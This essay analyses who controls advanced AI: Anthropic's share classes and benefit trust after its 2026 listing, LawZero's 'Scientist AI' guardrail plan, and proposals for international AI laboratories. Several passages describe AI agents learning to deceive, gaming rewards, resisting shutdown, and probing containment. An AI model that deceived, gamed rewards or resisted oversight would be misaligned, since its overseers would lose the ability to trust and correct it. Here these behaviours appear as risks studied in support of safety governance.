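Trustees need information to judge whether their directors are doing well. An agreement with Anthropic allows them to request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The charter also requires the company to give the trust advance notice of certain major actions. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026) found that, in the charter as it stood that autumn, these included handing a sufficiently capable model to someone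 else and a transfer of most of the company's shares.

Notice is much weaker than a veto. A trustee who learned that Anthropic was about to transfer a dangerous model would have to persuade the directors to stop the transfer, or replace some of them before it happened.

### What changed at the listing

Anthropic completed its public offering on 20 November 2026, selling 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the offering and a private sale to seven technology companies raised about $117 billion after costs. The investors in both sales gained little say over the company. The prospectus Anthropic filed in October describes five classes of stock, three of which exist only to allocate votes.

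| Class | Holder | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, at one vote per share |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
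| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

The trust elects four of the board's seven directors, a right it has had since February 2026, and the general vote elects the other three. The founders hold 50.1% of that vote through a single Class F share, so they can fill all three seats even if every other shareholder opposes them. Anthropic warned in its filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

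Until Anthropic's listing, holders of preferred stock, the class that venture investors usually buy, elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. Common shareholders elected the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, the company's chief executive and president. Investors no longer have a seat that they alone fill. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked its shareholders to approve the founders' new powers.

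Founder control is common among technology companies. Of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Anthropic's version is unusually durable in one respect. Zuckerberg's votes at Meta come from shares he owns, so he would lose votes if he gave enough of them away. The Class F share keeps its 50.1% of the votes even if the founders own few other shares or the company issues many new ones. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and they can do so without losing control.

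A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If no majority agrees, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders, so a deadlock among the founders would leave the decision to the public shareholders. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, Anthropic's board will then divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms. Only about a third of the directors would face election in any year, which would slow a hostile takeover. The Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust would outlast the founders' control and become the strongest power in the company.

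Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic after the listing, but their Class N stock carries no general voting rights. Any leverage they have comes from contracts. For instance, Anthropic's suppliers have rights over when it can draw financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner points out that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

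### The fourth seat and the employees

According to Zinner, filling one of the trust's four seats requires an approval besides the trust's own. Until that seat is filled, the trust holds three of the seven seats, the same number as the founders. Anyone who can withhold the approval can therefore keep the trust from having a majority, at least for a while.

Employees can influence such a dispute through their Class E shares. Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that these shares would act as tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. These accounts suggest that if the founders refused to accept a director chosen by the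 trustees, the employees would settle the matter.

Asking the employees has some merit, because they understand the models better than almost anyone else and might notice if the founders were exaggerating the case for a release. But they also work for the founders, and those who own stock would gain from a higher share price. Stokel-Walker recalls that when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, an employee revolt helped bring him back. Anthropic's structure gives its staff a formal way to have a similar effect.

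The founders also hear early about changes to the trust. The trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote, but they must first notify the board's nominating and governance committee, on which Daniela Amodei sits. Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, normally expects independent directors to do that committee's work. Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. The trust is meant to keep the board independent, but the resulting exemption has allowed an executive to join the committee that deals with appointments.

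### Who can change or end the trust

Anthropic wanted the trust to be hard to abolish but possible to repair. The 2023 rules therefore allowed three ways to make a major change:

- The trustees and the shareholders could agree on it.
- The trustees and the company's directors could agree on it, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board.
- A supermajority of shareholders could impose it without the trustees' consent.

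The time limit on agreements between trustees and directors makes sense, because an agreement between the two groups is hardly a check on either once the trustees can choose most of the directors. The trust gained that power in February 2026, so such agreements should no longer be an option.

The shareholders' override is the most important of the three, because it lets shareholders get rid of the trust that is supposed to restrain them. Anthropic called the override a "failsafe" and designed the required supermajority to grow as the trust gained seats. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor its lawyers' account included the percentages.

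The lawyers wrote in 2023 that the charter and the trust agreement used the same amendment procedures. But the charter that loops examined in October 2026, shortly before the listing, gave other shareholders no way to override the trust. It did allow the Class T share to be converted into ordinary stock, with both the trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes. The override and its percentage are therefore presumably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

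Since the listing, the override has probably been of little use to outside investors. If it depends on the general vote, no majority is possible without the founders, because all the other voting shares add up to 49.9%. The founders would also need votes from other shareholders. At a hypothetical threshold of 75%, they would need another 24.9 percentage points, or about half of the Class A votes. At 85%, they would need about 70% of those votes. Each founder already owns about 240 million Class A shares, which would count toward these totals.

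Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus suggests that the founders could end the trust more easily with the employees' support. If he is right, the trust's survival now depends much less on investors and more on whether the founders and the staff both turn against it. That protects the trust from Amazon or a hedge fund, but not from founders whom most employees support.

Anthropic also considered what would happen if the Class T share disappeared or passed to someone not committed to the mission. KSL reports that the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose would still bind directors, but only loosely.

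### When the trust's directors want to delay a model

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would bring in $5 billion over the next three months, but the four directors chosen by the trust want to spend those months on further safety tests. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the third director elected by the founders want to release the model now. They argue that a delay would achieve little while rivals continue, which is close to Anthropic's stated view that the industry has to slow down together.

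The board votes four to three for the delay. The founders' 50.1% does not help them, because the board, not the shareholders, runs the company, and each director has one vote. A shareholder resolution demanding a release would pass, but such resolutions are usually only advisory. The founders would also have trouble claiming that the delay threatened the company's survival, because Anthropic had just raised $117 billion and owed about $70.7 billion under its contracts for the year from October 2026. Shareholders could sue, but PBC law would probably protect the directors.

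The founders could most easily reverse the vote by persuading one of the four trust directors. An empty trust seat could help them nearly as much, because the vote would then be tied at three to three. The charter in force before the listing let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If the new charter kept that rule, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would break the tie.

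If none of the four directors changes position, the founders can appeal to the trustees, who can remove the directors. The founders cannot remove them through the general vote, because that power belongs to the Class T share. Adding seats would not obviously help either, because the trust's directors must make up a majority of the authorised board. The trustees might side with the founders if they thought the directors had misjudged the risk, and the delay would then end without any change to the rules.

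If the trustees back the directors, the founders need the employees' support. At least four of the seven founders would first have to agree to use the Class F share against the trust, assuming all seven were still members of the holding company. They would then have to persuade the staff, presumably with an argument about falling behind competitors. If they succeeded, the trust would lose and the founders could probably get a board willing to release the model. But a three-month delay might well be over before the campaign finished, and everyone at the company, and soon the press, would learn from the campaign that the directors thought the model was unsafe.

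The board appoints the chief executive, so the four directors could take the drastic step of replacing Dario Amodei if he ignored their decision. He would probably remain a director, because the founders can elect him to one of their three seats. The four would also have to consider whether the staff would leave the company with him.

So the directors could probably win a short delay, but a long one would be much harder because the founders would have time to organise the employees or wait until the seat that needs an additional approval comes up again. This assumes that the executives, who in this example want to release the model, have told the directors enough about its risks.

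The founders would also lose the same vote four to three if they wanted to wait and the trust's directors wanted to release. Each founder has a stake worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price, but they also started Anthropic partly because they were worried about AI. The trust makes the company safer only if its trustees choose directors who are at least as careful as the founders.

### What the trustees have done

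The trustees have mainly used their power to appoint directors. They chose Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026. According to loops, their other choices were Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and technology executive Jay Kreps. Hastings is now the lead independent director, and Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee.

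Kreps left in May, and by early October the trustees had still not replaced him. The board therefore had three trust directors and three others, and the chief executive could break ties. The trust seems to have had a working majority for only a few weeks that spring, though it had the legal right to one from February. Nothing suggests that Anthropic blocked a replacement, but the trust was created to act in emergencies, and after more than four months it had not filled the seat its majority depended on.

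Trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially about AI's risks and effects on society, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. This advice could matter a lot, but it is hard for outsiders to assess. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, goes further, saying the trust can block important decisions. That is probably true only in the sense that the directors it chooses can. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that Anthropic's prospectus explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy.

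Only Shah, the chair, remains of the trust's first five trustees. He now serves with Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October. One of the five seats was still vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

These people are distinguished and would be hard for a company to intimidate, but unlike Christiano, none of them is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees can hire or consult experts to evaluate a model, but they still need to recognise when the company's own experts are too optimistic, which is harder without a specialist in the group.

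The vacancy arose in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that he acted improperly as a trustee, but a trustee who can hope for a senior job at the company has some conflict of interest, even without owning stock. A rule that former trustees must wait two years before working for Anthropic would reduce this problem with few drawbacks.

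### Is the trust powerless?

In 2024, the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* questioned whether the trust had any real authority, because shareholders could override it on terms Anthropic had not disclosed. At the time, the trust elected just one of five directors. In the comments, one reader suspected that investors such as Google and Amazon had more power than the trust or the employees, since otherwise they would not have invested. Another replied that if the expected return is high enough, people do invest in companies that might be worth nothing.

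The later documents support the second reader. Amazon and Google together ended up with 28% of the company but no general votes. The trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board about a year before the deadline Anthropic had set in 2023, and the charter that loops examined did not let other shareholders convert the trust's special share without the trust's consent. The trust has some power, since it can seat three directors without anyone's approval and a fourth with approval.

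But the critics were right to worry about an override, although they expected it to come from investors rather than the founders. The founders gained their 50.1% only at the listing, and with the employees' support they may now be able to carry out an override themselves. The trust's independence has also not been tested in public. The founders could comfortably accept all of its reported actions, so there is no evidence yet of how it would behave in a dispute with them.

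The trust agreement, whose secrecy critics complained about, is still unpublished. It could show what majority can change or dissolve the trust, whose votes count towards that majority, and whether there are further rules about who may become a trustee. The Voting Agreement, also unpublished, may be equally important. The charter implies that the trust is a party to it, and loops thinks it could oblige the trustees to elect directors in a particular way. If it did, the trust might have much less freedom than its four seats suggest.

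The agreement would also determine who can sue the trustees. Morley and colleagues wrote that Anthropic can enforce it, as can groups of shareholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough, but they did not say how much or how long. Their list does not include members of the public, so only the company and its investors could sue the trustees for neglecting humanity's interests, and they would often have the most to gain from that neglect.

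## Laboratories that stay out of the commercial race

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell products and rely on their directors to resist commercial pressure. Some people think a safe developer should avoid that pressure by having nothing to sell. The main example is LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for research that led to modern AI. He wants LawZero to build a kind of AI that he thinks companies neglect because it makes less money, and to use it as a check on the kind they sell.

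### LawZero's money and directors

LawZero (2025) said in its founding statement that it chose the nonprofit form to be "insulated from market and government pressures" that could compromise safety. It grew out of Mila, the Quebec AI research institute that Bengio also founded, and began with just over 15 researchers. Its first donors included Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks.

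SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that at LawZero's launch, Bengio expected the $30 million he had raised to last about 18 months. A Gates Foundation grant of undisclosed size later took the total above $35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. At the planned rate of $20 million a year, the launch money would have run out around December 2026, so LawZero needed a much larger funder.

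In February 2026, Canada and Germany signed a declaration that identified LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). In September, they jointly committed up to C$300 million to LawZero (LawZero, 2026), or US$216 million (The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). The money will pay for more researchers, a Berlin office and computing infrastructure in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). LawZero has said it will spend mostly on computing. NVIDIA, which sells chips to frontier developers, has also donated some computing resources (LawZero, 2026).

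Public money weakens part of the original case for independence. On its home page, LawZero now thanks its "government partners" and describes itself as insulated from "market pressures", but does not mention pressure from governments. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in a statement quoted by BetaKit that the investment would help ensure AI is built "on Canadian terms". A minister with that aim might prefer research that helps Canadian companies compete, and could push for it when the grant comes up for renewal. LawZero has some protection from either government because it is funded by both, as well as by private donors.

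LawZero appointed its board in January 2026. Bengio told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that the directors would help decide whom to work with and how to share the research without letting it become "a tool of domination". LawZero's *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand* (2026) lists six members: Bengio, Nike Foundation founder Maria Eitel, historian Yuval Noah Harari, Mila's chief executive Valérie Pisano, former Rolls-Royce chief executive John Rose, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former Anthropic trustee who now works for Anthropic. Working for Anthropic while sitting on LawZero's board would be a clear conflict of interest, because LawZero hopes to police systems like Anthropic's.

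The announcement makes LawZero's board responsible for protecting the mission and for fundraising and computing strategy, but it does not explain who chooses the directors or who can remove them. LawZero has no shareholders to do either, so the directors do not answer to investors, but fewer people can replace them if they do a bad job.

### A system that predicts but has no goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe the technical plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They are worried about AI agents, systems that act in the world to achieve goals. Developers train these systems partly on writing by people, who sometimes lie and usually try to protect themselves, and the systems can learn to do the same. Developers also reward good results, which can teach a system to get the reward in ways nobody intended. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches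 the agent off, so a capable agent could come to resist human control even if nobody designed it to.

The paper argues that an AI is a dangerous agent only if it has intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. It proposes an alternative called "Scientist AI", which would be intelligent but have very little ability to act and no goals. It would answer questions about how likely things are.

Scientist AI has two parts. A "world model" generates theories that could explain the available data and estimates how probable each one is. An "inference machine" then uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer Y to a question X. The standard Bayesian formula for this kind of prediction is:

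P(Y given X and the data) = the sum, over all theories T, of P(Y given X and T) × P(T given the data)

Suppose an AI agent at a hospital is about to delete a folder of old files, and someone asks Scientist AI how likely this is to harm a patient. Its world model assigns a 90% probability to the theory that the files are duplicates, in which case the risk of harm is 0.1%. It assigns the other 10% to the theory that they are the only copies of some patients' records, in which case the risk is 40%. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 40%, or about 4.1%. A system that used only the most likely theory would put the risk at 0.1%.

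A language model learns to predict what people would write, which is often different from what is true. Scientist AI is meant to distinguish the two. If its training data contained the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", it would take this as evidence that somebody wrote the sentence, and separately estimate whether the claim was correct.

Several features are meant to stop the system from developing goals. Its training has a single best solution, so each question has one correct probability, and a perfectly trained system could not choose a different answer to influence people. It treats each question separately and has no lasting goals, so it should not carry a plan from one question to the next. Its forecasts could still change events, for example by affecting how people vote in an election. The paper therefore suggests asking the system what would happen in an imaginary world where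 it did not exist or could not affect anything.

The weak point is that no real system will be perfectly trained. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network would only approximate the correct probabilities, though they expect more computing power to improve the approximation. It is hard to know how much error is tolerable, and the errors could be largest in unfamiliar situations, where people would most need the system's advice. According to Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026), LawZero has since produced a formal safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. The safety case should help critics find doubtful assumptions, but tests on a large working system would be more convincing.

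### Using it to check AI agents

Scientist AI could help researchers interpret data and design experiments, but its most direct use in safety is as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and the guardrail would block the action if that probability was above a limit. If the hospital set the limit at 1%, the agent could not delete the files.

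People would have to set the limit, and a strict one takes a lot of staff time. If an agent took 10,000 harmless actions a day and the guardrail wrongly blocked 1% of them, staff would have to review 100 false alarms every day. A business in that position would be tempted to raise the limit until the alarms stopped, which would also remove some of the protection.

The full version of Scientist AI must be trained from scratch with a new method. Because dangerous agents might arrive before it is ready, Bengio and colleagues also plan, in the short term, to train an existing frontier model further as a guardrail that suggests what might go wrong with a proposed action. This would be much quicker, but the guardrail could inherit faults from the original model, including a tendency to deceive. LawZero would also depend at first on a model from the kind of developer it wants to check.

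This kind of guardrail would do little to stop people from deliberately misusing Scientist AI itself. They could ask it which action would best achieve a goal, carry out that action, report the result and ask again. The paper notes that this loop would turn the system into an agent and calls for security measures and laws to prevent that.

### Where the nonprofit form matters

Most of this argument is technical and doesn't depend on whether the laboratory is commercial. Whether an AI can be intelligent without having goals, and whether its predictions would be good enough to catch a harmful action, are questions that would have the same answers at Google as at LawZero.

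One argument for the nonprofit form is that companies will not develop such a system themselves. Goldman recalled Bengio saying in 2025 that companies were investing in agents because "That's where they can make the fast buck". Bengio is probably right about the full version, which could take years of research before it earned anything. The argument is weaker for the guardrail, because many firms make money from software that protects other software, and a hospital that used AI agents might pay for a guardrail that caught their mistakes.

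LawZero's noncommercial status would matter even more once Scientist AI worked. Someone could turn it into an agent with the simple loop described above, and the agent would probably be worth far more than the original. A company's investors would want the company to build that agent. LawZero has no investors, though a nonprofit can later decide it needs them, as OpenAI did after a few years.

A nonprofit could also be a more credible inspector than a developer. A company that checks its own agents loses sales when they fail the check, and it would be reluctant to show a competitor what they are doing. LawZero sells no agents, so it has less reason to favour one developer over another, but it can't make any developer use its guardrail.

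### The Allen Institute and Safe Superintelligence

The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, is a nonprofit in Seattle that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014. It trains language models called Olmo and gives them away. Many companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, but Ai2 also publishes the training data and code. Outsiders can then check, for instance, whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer in training.

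Ai2 thus contributes to safety by making AI easier to study, whereas LawZero is trying to design a safer kind of AI. Because Ai2 releases its models openly, it can't recall them after people have downloaded them, and those people can remove any safeguards. This is a fairly small problem while Olmo is well behind the frontier, since a criminal could get more help from other models. Releasing Scientist AI openly would be a much larger problem, because people could turn it into an agent.

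Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) is a for-profit company that tried to postpone commercial pressure. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started it in 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said its only product would be a safe AI far more capable than people, and that it would sell nothing until that AI was ready. By April 2025 investors had put in about $3 billion, most recently at a valuation of $32 billion.

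SSI's plan removes the pressure to meet product deadlines. But its investors' entire return depends on the release of one extremely powerful system, so the financial pressure to release would be greatest when a mistake would do the most damage. LawZero's donors, by contrast, would get no money from a release. In November 2025, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that SSI might depart from its plan and release something earlier, partly so the public could see what powerful AI was like.

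### Is LawZero too small to matter?

The main objection to noncommercial laboratories is that they can't afford enough computing power or staff to affect how the most capable AI turns out. The sums below cover different periods, but the gap between them is so large that this hardly matters.

| Organisation | Funding | Compared with LawZero |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero | Up to $216 million from Canada and Germany, 2026 | 1 |
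| Ai2 | $152 million over five years from the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA, 2025 | 0.7 times |
| SSI | About $3 billion from investors by April 2025 | 14 times |
| Anthropic | About $117 billion from its November 2026 share sales | 540 times |

The government's entire commitment to LawZero would cover about 27 hours of Anthropic's contractual obligations, which total $70.7 billion a year. It is also less than half the size of a C$725 million computing project by Cohere, a Canadian company that is not among the leading developers (Government of Canada, 2025).

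Salaries are also a problem. According to LawAI (2026), Meta reportedly offered a single researcher €190 million, more than the annual budget of the European AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute or their American counterpart. LawZero's whole grant is roughly as large, so it is quite well funded for an organisation that tries to make AI safer without selling it, though that is mostly because such organisations have so little money.

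LawZero's technical plan strengthens the objection. If Scientist AI becomes more reliable with more computing power, a laboratory with very little of it will get the least reliable version. A small guardrail might recognize that deleting patient records is risky, but it could easily miss a subtle flaw that a much more capable agent had put into a long program. An organization with far more computing power would probably have to build the version that protects people from the strongest agents.

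LawZero does not have to win the race if others copy its methods. Bengio's own career provides a good precedent. In 2014 he and two colleagues published an early form of attention, a technique that lets a neural network focus on the most relevant parts of its input. The idea came from a university laboratory, but companies with much more money scaled it up, and it became central to today's language models. However, companies adopted attention because it made their products better. They have much less reason to adopt a guardrail that blocks profitable actions unless customers demand it or the law requires it.

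The plan therefore includes regulation. Bengio and colleagues think that only global coordination can end the race between developers, and they hope governments will agree on limits more easily if a safer kind of AI already offers many of the same benefits. That seems plausible for medical research, where a system that suggests good experiments would be very useful. It is less plausible for office work, because employers want agents that do the work themselves.

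Timing is a further difficulty. Bengio told Goldman he was increasingly confident that the work could be finished "in a reasonable number of years", before misaligned AI became powerful enough to cause terrible problems, though he admitted that few people who focus on catastrophic risks share his optimism. He also said that OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good, which he attributed partly to motivated cognition, the habit of avoiding thoughts that threaten one's view of oneself. He may be right about why they believe this, but the belief could still be true.

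Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026) appealed directly to those companies' employees. If enough of them joined laboratories like LawZero, those laboratories would be less short of skilled staff but still short of computing power. The companies they left would still be building the most capable models, with fewer employees willing to object to a release.

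## International laboratories and a single shared project

A large group of states could afford far more computing power than LawZero, and some proposals would also have those states forbid anyone else to build the most capable models. People tend to call all of these ideas a "CERN for AI". In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, noted that the plans differ in how far they would replace existing developers or work beside them, and he wondered whether to keep using the term. An international laboratory would be one more developer unless states also restricted the others, and giving it a monopoly would require a treaty and a way to detect violations.

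### The governance of CERN and Intelsat

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 to share particle accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. Under its convention, richer members pay more, but each member has one vote in the governing Council. The Council appoints a Director-General, who runs the laboratory. The convention rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results.

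CERN's rules suit particle physics, which is expensive and produces little of commercial or military use. A large contributor can accept the same vote as a small one when the outcome won't make it lose a market or a war. CERN also never stopped anyone else from building accelerators, and the United States ran its own. CERN is therefore a good precedent for sharing an expensive machine, but a poor one for giving a single project a monopoly on developing general AI.

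Intelsat began in 1964 as an international consortium to run communications satellites. Its members voted in proportion to their investment. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created to represent the United States, started with 61% of the votes and also managed the system. Major decisions required at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, so Comsat needed 73.5% and could not act alone. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 limited any one member to 40% of the votes on the board. The members turned Intelsat into a private company in 2001.

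Intelsat is the closer precedent for AI in one respect, because satellites were commercially and strategically valuable and the United States was far ahead. It joined on terms that reflected its lead and later accepted less control.

### A European laboratory beside the private ones

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, has proposed a public laboratory that would leave private developers free to continue their own work. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The EU, member governments and some companies would promise most of the money in advance. The laboratory could earn more by licensing models and renting out spare computers.

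That budget is less than Anthropic alone owes under its contracts for a single year, so the laboratory would probably not start at the frontier. It could still do a great deal of safety research. CFG would reserve at least a quarter of spending on staff and computing for basic work on making AI reliable and understandable. A quarter of €30 billion is €7.5 billion, more than 30 times what Canada and Germany have committed to LawZero.

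CFG bases its research model more on ARPA, the American defence research agency that built the forerunner of the internet, than on CERN. A programme director would spend three months defending a plan before experts, then get five to seven years and wide freedom to hire teams at universities and companies. CFG expects most of these programmes to fail and thinks the laboratory would be worthwhile even if only 10% met their goals. In-house teams at a secure site would handle work with dangerous uses, such as research that could help people attack computer networks.

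The founders would be EU and neighbouring countries, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to the sensitive work. Partial members would pay less and see only the non-sensitive work, an arrangement CFG compares to CERN's associate members and observers. CFG also likes CERN's rule that members commit to at least seven years of funding, because AI chips last about four years and a laboratory that lost its funding after three would soon be left with obsolete chips.

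CFG departs from CERN on voting. Each country would send one political representative to a governing board, but CFG suggests weighting their votes partly by investment and requiring a weighted supermajority for major decisions. The European Commission might hold a tie-breaking seat. The board would appoint the executive director and could replace them. Companies would have only an advisory role.

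The board would also have to approve major decisions to scale up or distribute a model, after a proposal from a panel of independent experts. So a dangerous model would stay inside the laboratory unless governments agreed to release it. At OpenAI, by contrast, the safety committee apparently has to step in to stop a release.

But governments also have commercial motives. CFG wants the laboratory to improve Europe's competitiveness and security "from day one", and a minister whose country had paid €5 billion would want results before the next election. CFG proposes to keep politicians out of daily decisions. That would make it harder for them to steer grants to their own companies, but they would still decide on releases.

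CFG's plan for sharing models is sensible for security, but it also means that the laboratory would earn the most from the models it had the most reason to hold back. CFG would publish the weights of fairly harmless models so that small companies could build on them, and license riskier models to selected firms. For the most dangerous models, the laboratory would keep the weights and sell access itself, which CFG thinks could bring in more money than the research programmes cost.

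CFG rejects CERN's legal form because states take years to set up a treaty organisation. It prefers a Joint Undertaking, a kind of public-private partnership under EU law. EuroHPC, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, has this form and was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. But it then struggled to hire, and auditors reviewing its 2023 accounts found that it had recruited only 21 more people, for a total of 36. A laboratory competing with OpenAI for researchers would need to be much better at hiring, and CFG proposes letting it pay competitive salaries.

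### A contained laboratory for safety research

Other proposals are more concerned with danger than with competitiveness. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) examines why countries worried about very advanced AI might study it together, and compares this with an "AGI Manhattan Project" run by one country. It uses Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, where scientists handle viruses such as Ebola, as a guide to how the joint laboratory should operate and make decisions, and also discusses how to prevent leaks.

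Biosafety laboratories show that scientists will accept strict rules when the danger is obvious. They are a weaker model for containing AI. A thief has to carry a virus out of the building, but can copy a model's weights over a computer network and leave the original in place. A capable AI agent might also look for weaknesses in the guards' procedures, which a virus does not do.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues also consider what the laboratory should do if it discovers a global threat. Suppose its researchers found a cheap way to make existing models help design a virus. Developers would need the details to fix the problem, but each additional person told could misuse them. The members would need to agree in advance on whom to tell, because each government would otherwise be tempted to inform its own companies first.

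A safety laboratory could leave commercial developers alone, as a public health institute leaves drug companies alone. An earlier proposal with the same lead author, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, goes much further and would allow very high-risk AI only inside an international joint laboratory. Someone would then have to decide what counts as very high-risk, and each government would have a reason to classify its own companies' work as safe.

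Law professor Kevin Frazier also favours an international research body, but with less regulation alongside it. His paper *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (2024) argued that AI was at such an early stage that research should take priority over regulation. The argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because waiting for better evidence carries little risk while models are weak but more as they become more capable.

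### An Intelsat for general AI

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes that a group of mainly democratic countries build general AI together. Forethought presents the proposal as tentative work in progress, but it is unusually specific and includes a draft treaty.

The nine founding members would be five countries that already share intelligence with one another (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four important suppliers to the chip industry (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other countries, including China, could buy in later. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely.

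Members would agree not to use more than 10²⁷ computing operations to train a model outside the project without the project's approval. They would also have to let inspectors check that any such model could not do much to automate AI research. The project could change the threshold and would probably have to lower it often. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, training a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take about 4 × 10²⁵ in three years, far below the original limit.

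The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which would employ most of the developers. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt, and it would own the resulting models. Companies could buy non-voting shares in the project and receive profits. Forethought admits that this spending would bring general AI sooner, but accepts that in return for a large lead over everyone else, which would allow the project to slow down at the most dangerous points. This is a good trade only if the members would use the lead to slow down.

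Countries that stayed out of the project but obeyed the limit would be "in good standing". They would get access to the project's models, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and 10% of the equity. Half of that equity would be split equally among these countries and half by population. If 180 countries qualified and the project paid out $1 trillion, each would get about $280 million from the equal half, and a country with a tenth of their combined population would get another $5 billion. Countries that broke the limit would lose all this, and members would stop trading AI products with them.

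To join a shared project, the United States would have to give up some control over an industry it already leads. Forethought thinks it might do so to share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. The other founders could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, and Forethought suggests that they form a coalition before negotiating. These threats would be much more credible if governments believed that general AI was close, because a country that expected AI to be about as important as the internet would be unlikely to risk a trade war with the United States over it.

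### Which members could block a decision

Forethought takes its voting system from Intelsat. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, the eight other founders 15% between them, countries in good standing 10%, and later buyers 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

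The result depends on whose shares carry votes. Companies have no votes, and it is unclear whether countries in good standing would have votes if they did not join. The table shows three possibilities, counting each percentage point of equity as one vote.

| Whose equity votes | Total votes | Votes needed for two-thirds | Extra votes the US needs | Votes that opponents of the US need to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
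| Founders only, before anyone else buys in | 67 | 44.7 | None | More than 22.3, but they have only 15 |
| Founders, and countries that have bought all 23 points | 90 | 60 | 8 | More than 30 of their 38 |
| All equity | 100 | 66.7 | 14.7 | More than 33.3 of their 48 |

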